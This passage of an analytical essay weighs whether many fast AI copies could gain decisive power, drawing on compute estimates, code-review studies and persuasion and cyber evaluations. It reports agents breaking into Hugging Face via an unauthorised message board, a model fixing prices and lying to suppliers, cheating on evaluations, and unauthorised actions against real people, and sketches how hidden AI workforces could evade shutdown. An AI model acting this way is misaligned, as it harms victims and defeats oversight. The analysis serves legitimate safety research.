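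One reader objected that the developer might have spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that after a speculative project had succeeded so spectacularly, its backers would probably raise the same amount again. Even if they did not, computing would keep getting cheaper, and someone would soon be able to afford both to train such a system and to run it.

### The estimate with current figures

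Most of the numbers for repeating the calculation with GPT-5 come from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and the calculation below uses 300 billion. Epoch AI also estimates that humans think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day.

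GPT-5 often needs more tokens than that to do a person's work. On software tasks from the research group METR that take a person an hour, it typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At a million tokens per hour of human work, an eight-hour working day would take 8 million.

The calculation needs the amount of computation used in training, but developers seldom publish it, so the calculation assumes 10^26 operations. The chips OpenAI was then using to run its models could perform that many in about ten days. A working year is counted as 250 days.

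| | Karnofsky's future system | GPT-5 at 8 million tokens a day | GPT-5 at 240,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for training | 10^30 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Operations for one worker's year | 3 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^19 |
| Workers for a year | About 300 million | About 170,000 | About 5.6 million |

The new result is at least 50 times smaller than Karnofsky's, almost entirely because he assumed a training run 10,000 times as large. Running a worker for a year takes less computation than he expected, although his copies work around the clock, which is more than four times the hours. If the true training figure is 10^27, the numbers in the last two columns rise tenfold.

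OpenAI also has many more chips than one training run needs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers on all the chips it used to serve its models, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by a common estimate for the human brain, 10^15 operations per second, gives only about 100,000 workers.

These workers are equivalent to people only on tasks the model can already do, so seven million copies of a system that cannot run a factory still cannot run one. Where the model can do the work, the savings are large. An hour of debugging by an engineer costs $50 to $100, while Epoch AI estimated that the same job costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5.

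Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's most advanced Nvidia chips, which made up about 40% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second running a leading open model. The low figure is for tasks in which the model has to keep track of a very long text, as agents often do. If a worker's day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, 500 million tokens a second is equivalent to 5 to 54 million workers, or at most about 1% of the world's working-age population.

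That capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year. If the growth continued and nothing else changed, the same calculation would give as many digital workers as working-age people in about four to six years. In the meantime, Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, so every additional copy needs chips that paying customers also want.

### Speed

Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, or about 1,600 words a minute, which is about four times Epoch's figure for the speed of human thought. People typically read around 240 words a minute and type around 40, so a model at this speed writes about seven times as fast as they read and 40 times as fast as they type. Running for 24 hours without a break, one instance would write 3 million tokens, equal to nearly 13 working days of human thought.

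An AI that writes quickly does not necessarily work quickly, because its tokens may achieve less than human thoughts do. At 35 tokens a second, GPT-5 would need between 48 minutes and 8 hours to write the tokens it used on METR's one-hour tasks, so a single instance would be much slower than a person on the most demanding ones. However, models can run faster than this minimum speed, and newer ones may need fewer tokens.

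Forecasts for the near future are much higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. That speed would be 500 words a second, about 19 times the speed that Epoch AI assumes users expect.

In principle, AI systems could run much faster still. AISafety.info points out that signals in a computer can travel millions of times as fast as signals in the brain, so a machine could do a brain's computation in a millionth of the time if it used a million times the computing power. Extra speed therefore requires the same hardware as extra copies, and chips that run a million copies at human speed could at best run one copy a million times as fast.

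Current chips fall far short of that trade. To write each token, they must read the model's weights from memory, and they cannot start on the next token until they have finished. The open model in Epoch AI's analysis takes up 500 gigabytes, which a rack of 72 chips can read in just under a millisecond. With the delays Epoch AI infers from tests of real systems, one stream of text would reach roughly 130 tokens a second. A smaller model that drafts several tokens ahead might triple that. More racks would let the owner run more copies but would do much less to speed up each one. Chips designed for speed could do better, though a millionfold gain remains theoretical.

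### What happens to the gain when people have to wait

Waiting for people limits the gain from faster thinking, just as waiting for experiments does. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If a team spends 20% of its time waiting for signatures and deliveries, and everything else becomes 50 times as fast, the project becomes less than five times as fast.

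Software development is the best place to look for this effect, because AI has changed it more than any other kind of work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

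Developers who had adopted every generation of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose in four app marketplaces, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

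Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by the way machine and human work depend on each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weight on both inputs, is

Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work that arrives from the AI-assisted stage and H is the human effort spent on checking and finishing it. Both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and making A infinite raises it by only 26%. If that output then passes through a second human stage of the same kind, the final gain is about 10%. So an unlimited supply of machine work could add very little for as long as people remain necessary at each later stage.

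Human workers may not remain necessary, or their employers may stop waiting for them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague normally checks before it becomes part of the program. The company reached the target in the tenth month. The paper attributes a rise of about 46% in pull requests per developer to the AI tools, after allowing for trends that affected everyone.

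Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by automating the checks. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%.

The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. This is weak reassurance, because the measure misses problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody on the staff understands. He and colleagues also studied a single firm, which was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what its engineers spent on it.

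A broader sample shows a less consistent decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. But among developers the paper classes as fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% before agents came into use to below 30% afterwards.

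Some of the delays that limit AI's speed are therefore also a form of human control. A reviewer who takes two days to approve a change slows the AI down, but can also reject the change. Competition gives companies a reason to remove that delay. The small rise in releases is fair evidence that AI's speed makes little difference at present, but sceptics cannot assume that this will last.

### Coordination

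A human genius who hires a thousand people has to find them, train them and persuade them to work towards the genius's goals. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Patel (2025) imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems as capable as people. Patel claims that the company's main advantages over a human firm would come from its workers being digital, no matter how intelligent they are.

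A firm staffed by AI systems could copy its best engineer, experience included, as many times as its chips allowed. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would have no private ambitions that differed from the chief executive's, and a central model could learn from all their work with customers and projects. Human companies cannot copy themselves this way, which may be why the best ones do not take over every industry.

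Patel doubts that one firm would necessarily own everything. Companies grow when it is cheaper to organise work internally than to buy it from others, and AI would make internal organisation much cheaper. But a very large firm can lose touch with what customers want, and profits and losses correct this only if the firm still has to compete. He gives the whole scenario a probability of only 25%.

His warning about shareholders matters more for takeover. Shareholders already know less about a company than its managers do. In an automated firm, the managers would know nearly everything about the business, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. The shareholders would keep their legal rights over the company but might be unable to judge whether it was still serving them.

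Much of this goes beyond what AI systems normally do now. Developers generally fix a model's weights before releasing it, so an instance that learns something at work does not automatically pass it on to the others. Agents mostly share knowledge by writing text that other agents read. But they can do this on a large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

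That is nearly 60 messages or files per agent. Few people could assemble 700 capable collaborators within days, and a brilliant scientist would have no special advantage in doing so. However, around 500 of the agents did not join. The count does not show whether they declined or were busy with something else, but a common developer and a shared channel were not enough to make every agent act together.

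Identical weights do not guarantee identical goals either. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate, its two instances work against each other. Copies can conflict even when their goals sound the same. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, they may have to compete for chips. One reader of Karnofsky's post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that even a small difference in goals could break down cooperation between very powerful systems. Karnofsky replied that he saw no clear answer, but thought it reasonably likely that systems developed by similar methods would have more in common with each other than with people.

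### Where groups of agents fail

Adding copies of a model helps most when a problem splits into separate parts, or when many attempts are useful and a correct answer is easy to recognise. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 copies will solve it. But if the solution depends on an idea that the model never produces, adding copies will not help.

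The same limit applies when copies vote or average their judgements. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, N copies count as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judges. When ρ is 0.1, a hundred copies count as about nine and a million as about ten. Human experts with different training can have less correlated errors, so a group of them can count as more independent judges than a far larger group of copies.

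In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds a similar pattern in experiments. Adding agents solves many problems faster, but it improves their ability to solve harder problems by less and less, and that improvement may stop. He considers these some of the strongest diminishing returns in AI, and argues that models of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from parallel work than experiments have found. He admits that he has less data than he would like, and his projections to a billion agents go far beyond the scale of the experiments.

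The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. If they are right, the solution is a striking exception to Naam's pattern. But separating the swarm's contribution from the model's quality would require comparing the swarm with a single instance of the model given the same computing power.

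People who build these systems describe more mundane failures. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports on talks by software founders who run large numbers of agents. One of them, Clement Pang, said that models often stop early because they wrongly judge a task complete, and that his software has to track conflicting tasks. Because an agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, his agents avoid losing track of a long job by briefing new agents to take over.

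Forgetting has some benefits. Pang found that agents that review code without having seen the earlier discussion regularly notice options the original agent missed, so giving copies different information is one way to make their errors less alike. These are practitioners' impressions of tools that change every few months, so they are better evidence that the problems exist now than that they will last.

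Most organisations are still far from running an automated firm. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives that Inc. Russia reported in late 2026, only about 15% said their companies used several coordinated agents on a large scale, and 42% were testing a small number. OpenAI is well ahead. According to its *How agents are transforming work*, the top 1% of its own daily users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026. That equals only two or three agents working around the clock for each person.

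### Owners, rivals and defenders

Copies of an AI system need chips, which people own. At Cisco, according to the same report in Inc. Russia, managers have a budget for tokens and can switch off an agent that isn't worth what it costs. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of being switched off would hinder AI systems that turned against people, but he thinks a large population of them would find a way around it. They could recruit or trick people to rent servers for them, or use a company's own servers while appearing to do its work. He argues that even a modest amount of property could house a huge population of AI systems, perhaps underground.

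Epoch AI's figures suggest that running a large hidden workforce of AI agents would be difficult with the hardware of late 2025. If the agents worked with very long texts and used as many tokens as GPT-5 does, one rack of 72 chips could do the work of roughly 100 to 1,100 people. A hidden workforce equivalent to one million people would therefore need between 900 and 9,000 racks, or 2% to 19% of all such racks in the world. Each rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so together they would draw between 100 megawatts and a gigawatt, and a gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear reactor. A new building that used so much electricity would be hard to hide.

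A thousand workers would fit in ten racks or fewer, which is much easier to conceal. A large workforce could also hide in existing data centres if the owners did not notice what their chips were doing. The numbers will change as models become more efficient. The calculation makes a secret workforce of millions unlikely for now, but it does not rule out a small group that steals money or information.

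Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately limit human-level AI to a small share of the available computing power. He thinks this could be even more dangerous, because an escaped system would find plenty of unused chips and few competitors for them. The growing shortage that Epoch AI describes makes this less likely for now, since somebody is already paying to use most of the good hardware.

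Rival AI systems could be the strongest protection against a takeover, because they have the same advantages as the hostile ones. If a group of hostile instances controlled 1% of the world's AI chips, its opponents could run 99 equally fast instances of a similar model for every one of the group's. Copying therefore gives an AI an advantage over people, but not over rival AI systems with more chips. Numbers matter a great deal in open conflict, as in Lanchester's models, and here they would favour the defenders.

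Karnofsky replies that this assumes the defenders' AI systems stay loyal. He argues that if AI systems in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with each other, the outcome depends on the total strength of AI against humanity, and a balance of power between companies or countries does not help. He is right if those conditions hold, but they are demanding. Systems from competing developers, working for different users, would have to find and trust each other, and act together before anyone exposed them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all came from one company, so the attack is little evidence that systems from different companies would cooperate.

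He adds that civil wars and revolutions can break out quickly once the rebels see a chance to succeed together, so people might get little useful warning. A reader on the forum replied that people often have competing interests in a civil war, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, which should make it easier for people to unite. The reader admitted that humanity has not always cooperated well on global problems.

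Defenders may also have to rely on AI because people are too slow. In IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026), Arvind Parthasarathi, who heads a security company, says some AI incidents go "from zero to max in 90 minutes". Nidhi Aggarwal of the security firm HackerOne adds that agents move too fast for a person to approve each step, so companies need safeguards that people design in advance. Automated defence can match an attacker's speed, but if the defending system is a copy of the attacking one, it may have the same blind spots or the same goals. Using models from several developers would reduce that risk.

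### Do these advantages answer the argument from geniuses?

People whose argument relies on AIs copying themselves concede the weaker version of the sceptics' conclusion, that human-level intelligence alone is not enough for decisive power. Karnofsky says his argument works without superintelligence, as long as a population of AIs with ordinary human ability has enough computers, money and allies. In the notation P(I, R), he is describing an agent with human-level I and an enormous R.

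But the same advantages weaken the sceptics' argument from history. A genius could never use money to create more people like himself, only to hire assistants who were less able and had their own aims. An AI system that could spend its earnings on chips would gain more workers as capable as itself, and these could earn more money. Intelligence and resources would then increase each other in a way they never have for a person, so the careers of human geniuses are poor evidence about how such a process would end.

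Copies could also have useful traits besides intelligence. AISafety.info points out that developers could train a system to have determination and courage, which some people think matter more to success. A commenter correctly objected that more courage is not always better, since it can ruin a business as well as build one. But a developer could look for the best mix of traits and then copy it, whereas people have to make do with the temperament they have. Some of the traits that separate powerful people from brilliant ones would therefore be easier to give to a machine.

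The sceptics' best reply is that an AI system starts without R. It does not own the chips it runs on, and every copy exists because someone chose to pay for it. This reply is convincing for the systems of 2026. The hardware can support at most tens of millions of digital workers on demanding tasks, their owners can switch them off, and human bottlenecks still cancel most of the gain from their speed. The reply will become less convincing if computing capacity keeps more than tripling every year while companies hand over more of the checking to machines, because people could then own the hardware without knowing what it was doing.

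## What data could show how power changes with intelligence?

Both sides of the debate depend on how power changes with intelligence, which nobody has measured above the human range. *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*, a question posted on LessWrong, suggests some ways to start measuring it. The post notes that most arguments for existential risk from AI assume that control grows rapidly with intelligence, an assumption its author had not seen anyone quantify. If control did not grow this way, people could stay safe by remaining more numerous and physically stronger than AI systems, or by keeping most of the world's computing power for themselves.

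One proposal is to count the software flaws that security researchers of different intelligence discover. Finding a flaw that lets an intruder into a system gives a person a small amount of power that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. But the counts would also depend on which programs researchers choose to examine, how many hours they work and whether they are the first to report a flaw. A fairer test would give people with known intelligence scores the same unfamiliar program, with the same planted flaws, for the same number of hours. AI models could take the same test.

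The author also suggests comparing the intelligence of successful politicians and media personalities with their height and looks. Swedish military registers contain test scores and heights for men, and strangers could rate the candidates' campaign photographs. Researchers should include losing candidates, because a sample of only winners distorts the relations between traits. They could then estimate how many extra votes go with one SD more of each trait. For chief executives, test scores had considerably more weight than height in the Swedish data, but heading a company does not depend on how voters react to a face.

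A third idea is to look at how these traits vary in the whole population, assuming that evolution mostly favoured people who could influence others. This is the weakest proposal because large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, so the level of human intelligence reflects these drawbacks as well as its benefits.

The author would measure intelligence above the human range by how quickly a system proves new theorems, weighted by their importance. Mathematics is also useful for studying the top of the human range, because its contests can distinguish between people whom ordinary tests cannot tell apart.

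### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who last took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. About 8% won gold medals. That is roughly 19 people a year, or about one in six million of the people born in a typical year, though most of the others never had a chance to compete. By contrast, one man in 25 got the top mark on the Swedish military test.

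Agarwal and Gaule compared each person's score with their later career in mathematics. Among people from the same country and the same year's contest, each additional point went with:

- a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics
- 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations
- a 0.03 percentage point higher chance of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics

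The last figure is large for such a rare prize, since only 0.2% of the whole group won one.

A difference of 11 points therefore corresponds to about a third more publications and nearly 60% more citations, if the percentages compound. Because the straight line fits the logarithm of publications, the number of papers grows faster at higher scores. These results give no evidence that returns flatten at the top. Points on the hardest problems also predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones.

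The gap was widest for exceptional work. Among people with doctorates in mathematics, an Olympiad gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of one of the world's top ten mathematics departments. This ratio is imprecise because 0.2% of 4,710 is only about nine people. Olympiad scores also reflect training and enthusiasm, and Agarwal and Gaule do not claim that the scores measure innate ability.

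The study also shows how much circumstances matter among people this able. At the same Olympiad score, contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income ones. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate. Dividing these gaps by the gain per point suggests that coming from a poor country had as large an effect as scoring 13 to 16 points lower, which is more than one SD of the scores. In the notation P(I, R), this is a rough exchange rate between I and R, but for mathematical output instead of power. Some of the gap may have other causes. Agarwal and Gaule mention that contestants from poorer countries may train harder for the contest, or may care less about mathematics for its own sake.

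To learn about power, researchers would have to follow the same people into company ownership and politics. One of them, Nicușor Dan, won two gold medals in the 1980s and became president of Romania in 2025. If 500 of the roughly 3 billion people born in the same period as the contestants have led a country, a random group of 4,710 would contain about 0.001 national leaders on average. One leader is far more than that, but a single case can't establish a rate, especially when people noticed it only after he became president.

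*Finding Young Einsteins*, by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, extends the approach to all the international science Olympiads, which produce about 1,000 medallists a year. Twenty years of medallists would make a group more than four times the size of the mathematical one and would include people with less specialised talents.

### Why invention is not power

Inventors are a useful comparison because their ideas are worth money. In Finland, Philippe Aghion and other economists linked conscripts' test scores to patent records. According to Agarwal and Gaule, that research found a significant but fairly weak correlation between spatial ability and becoming an inventor. A correlation doesn't show whether the relation gets steeper or flatter at the highest scores. A better study would report the share of men at each test score who became inventors, and how much that share differed between brothers with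 different scores.

Family background could explain part of the correlation. *2022 Klein Lecture Parental Education and Invention*, by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, uses data on 1.45 million Finns. Children of richer parents were more likely to become inventors, but the link was much weaker after the researchers allowed for the parents' education. They used distance to the nearest university to separate the effect of parents' education from other differences between families, and found that the effect was large. A conscript with highly educated parents may have a higher test score and a better chance of inventing something, even if the score itself contributes little.

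Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues also traced who gained from inventions between 1988 and 2012. *On the Returns to Invention within Firms* estimates that inventors received only 8% of the total private return, which is what an invention earned for everyone connected with the firm. Entrepreneurs received over 44%, blue-collar workers about 26%, and white-collar workers the rest.

Part of the entrepreneurs' share compensates them for risk, since they start with significant losses. Still, the person who has the idea mostly does not get the money, and usually has no say over how the firm uses it. An AI model that invents something for a company gets no share. This is a strong reason not to treat research ability as a measure of power.

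The argument is weaker for inventions that people can use in secret. An engineer who designs a better engine needs a factory and customers, but someone who finds a new way into a computer network can use it without asking anyone. Data on hacking are therefore more useful than data on patents for testing whether ability brings control.

### Scores on simulated cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures hacking tasks by how long human experts would need to complete them. It then estimates the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an AISI post from May 2026, reports that the institute's estimate of how long this figure takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February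 2026. Doubling every 4.7 months amounts to nearly a sixfold increase each year.

Two models then beat both trends. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. The scale is no longer informative for models this good, because it has so few long tasks and the longest takes experts only 12 hours.

AISI also runs longer simulated attacks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert around 20 hours. One version of Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). The later version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.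 In July 2026, a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that the most capable American models reached step 28.5 of the corporate attack on average, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17.

In a long attack, a small gain in ability can produce a sudden change in results. Suppose a model must get all 32 steps right and has the same independent chance of success at each. At 90% per step, it finishes the attack 3% of the time. Raising the chance per step from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the share of networks it takes over, from 30% to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry, so this example illustrates how results could jump but does not explain AISI's results.

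Rising scores do not show how power changes with intelligence, because newer models differ from older ones in training and design as well as in general ability. The targets are also easier than real ones. AISI says its simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and models are not penalized for triggering alerts. A more useful test would put paid defenders on the network and vary their budget. For each model, researchers could then find the budget that holds its success rate to 50%. If each new model required a much larger defence budget than the last, returns to ability would be rising in a sense that matters for takeover.

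### How persuasion grows with model size

Persuasion is closer to political power than hacking is, and researchers have measured it in much larger samples. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Some of the models were trained with more than 10,000 times as much computation as others.

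Each tenfold increase in computation added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Going from one unit of computation to ten therefore adds as much persuasion as going from ten to a hundred, so the gain from each extra unit falls steeply as computation grows. But computation is a resource developers use to make a model intelligent, not a direct measure of intelligence. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of computation, the same data would show persuasion rising in a straight line with intelligence.

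Training for the task mattered more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points, while the line predicts 3.2 points for a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers also built a system that generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the one most likely to change the listener's mind. Using this system, a model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o.

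Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This is evidence against the idea that an AI would persuade people mainly by finding each person's weaknesses. Telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports a later set of experiments that tested AI models against people who are unusually good at persuasion. Both held typed conversations with members of the public. The human persuaders included top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues.

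| Persuader | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

These results give some idea of how much room there is above the best human persuaders, which was previously little more than guesswork. AI was further ahead of the elite debaters than the debaters were ahead of ordinary people. The best of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect 4 points smaller than AI's. So the best human persuaders are not close to the limit of what is possible, at least in typed conversations.

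Most of AI's lead came from speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This is one of the closest experiments so far to the one that the debate over AI takeover needs, because it changed a model's speed and message length but not its intelligence. Based on the trend line from the 2025 study, AI would need roughly 400 times as much training computation to regain the 4.2 points it lost. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods.

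The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true. Unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and constrained AI about 12. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, as the researchers' fitted line assumes, another gain of 4.2 points would require about 114 claims. At the AI's usual number of words per claim, that is nearly 6,000 words, which would take most people about 25 minutes to read. Human attention would soon limit this method, however intelligent the model became.

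AI also got people to act. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers may be better in person than in a typed chat.

In a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuasive AI may still be unable to reach the people it targets, and that few people outside a paid survey would spend 14 minutes arguing with it. A leader needs much more than a change of opinion, because followers have to stay loyal for years and make sacrifices.

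A study of persuasion as a form of power would run for months and let participants hear from rival AI models. Each model would get the same number of messages and words, and participants would decide something that mattered, such as who controls a shared fund. The researchers could then see whether a more capable model gained more control or only won more arguments.

### Shops, markets and negotiation

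Business trials directly measure how much money AI models make. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which each model runs a vending machine business with the same starting balance. In February 2026 the company reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had set a record. During these tests, the model agreed on prices with rival machines and lied to suppliers. Some of the financial gain from greater ability may therefore come from being better at breaking rules, which the studies of Swedish careers could hardly detect.

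Real customers have been harder to manage than simulated ones. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an earlier Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Staff talked it into discounts, and the shop lost money. Better models and procedures later improved the results. The shop tested resistance to manipulation as much as commercial skill, and a simulation whose customers never try to cheat would not test that resistance.

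Trading with real money avoids simulated customers but makes luck a much bigger factor. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. After about two weeks, two had made a profit and four had lost money. Giving each model the same budget was good design, but one run per model shows almost nothing. Suppose a better model really earned 5 percentage points more per run, and results typically varied by 40 points from run to run. Researchers would need about 1,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

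Negotiation games measure how well a player can gain allies. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played in an anonymous online league for Diplomacy, a board game that players win by making and breaking alliances. Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This shows that a machine can gain cooperation from people who don't know it is a machine. But the players started with similar resources, and nobody risked anything outside the game.

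### An experiment that could measure the curve

Each of these trials covers part of the problem. A better experiment would combine them in a closed simulation with companies, elections, news media and computer networks, where both people and AI systems take part. Researchers would give one model a fixed budget, set of permissions and number of copies. They would run the simulation many times, then replace the model with a more capable one and change nothing else.

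Next, they would repeat the whole series with larger budgets, then with wider permissions, and then with more copies, changing one condition at a time. Three budgets, three levels of permission and four numbers of copies would give eight settings for each model. Running six models 20 times in each setting would require 960 simulations.

Let W be the wealth that a model controls at the end, B its starting budget, N the number of copies and I its ability. A simple way to analyse runs with the same permissions is to fit the equation

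ln W = a + bI + c ln B + d ln N

Here b is the gain from one more step of ability, c measures the gain from money, and d measures the gain from copies. One step of ability has the same effect as multiplying the budget by e^(b/c). If b were 0.3 and c were 0.6, a model would need about 65% more money to do as well as a model one step above it.

This exchange rate avoids much of the problem that intelligence has no natural units. Researchers can measure how large a budget the weaker model needs to match the stronger one, without deciding how much more intelligent the stronger one is. Odds chess similarly measures a player's advantage by how many pieces they can give up and still play an even game. If one model needs twice the budget to match its successor, the next needs three times, and the one after that needs ten times, the advantage from ability is accelerating. If no budget is enough, the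 stronger model has crossed a threshold.

The equation treats ability, money and copies as separate contributions, which may be wrong. AISI's results suggest that they interact. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that scores rose with the logarithm of the computing power available during the attack, with no plateau. Older models gained little from more computing power, while AISI found that recent ones benefited disproportionately. A more intelligent model may therefore make better use of each extra resource, in which case the power-intelligence curve is steeper for an AI that already has more resources. The analysis would need an extra term, such as I × ln B, to capture this.

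Measuring wealth is also not enough, because power means getting what one wants despite resistance. At the end of each run, the researchers could tell the other participants that the model was hostile and ask them to take back everything it controlled. The share it kept would be a far better measure of takeover ability than its bank balance. A model that earned a fortune but lost all of it within a day would have had only the power that others granted it.

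People with known test scores should take the model's place in some runs of the simulation, with the same budget and permissions. Their results would show whether the curve relating power to intelligence in machines continues the human one. If people with very high scores gained little power but more capable models gained a lot, the record of human geniuses would be a poor guide to AI.

### What would distort the result

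A model's test scores can misrepresent its ability. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may reflect a trick that works only in the test. Low scores can mislead too. AISI normally limits how much text a model can process per task, and it found that raising such limits changes both measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Researchers also have to decide whether to give models the same amount of computing power or money, which could produce different curves because a larger model usually costs more to run.

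Simulated opponents are a more serious problem. If the voters and managers in the simulation are language models, a more capable model may win by exploiting habits that real people do not have. It might also find a bug that creates money. Including real people would help, but they would know that losing has no lasting consequences. Real governments and companies would change their rules after an attack, so the defenders should be able to learn between runs.

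Some models might recognise the simulation. In April 2026, AISI described an agent that had identified the institute by name from inside a closed test environment and inferred who one of its human operators was. A model that knows it is being tested may avoid seizing control even if it could, and a well-trained model may refuse whether or not it knows. The experiment would then measure willingness more than ability. Running it both with and without an instruction to gain as much control as possible would help separate the two.

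That instruction makes it essential to keep the simulation closed. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An experiment that rewards a model for gaining influence could cause the harm it was meant to predict, especially with the most capable models.

Records from ordinary use would be safer to collect, but people choose what each system may do. Companies tend to give better models larger budgets and more freedom, so the models would seem to gain power through ability when people had given it to them. Restrictions on the most capable models would make power seem to rise less steeply with intelligence than it does.

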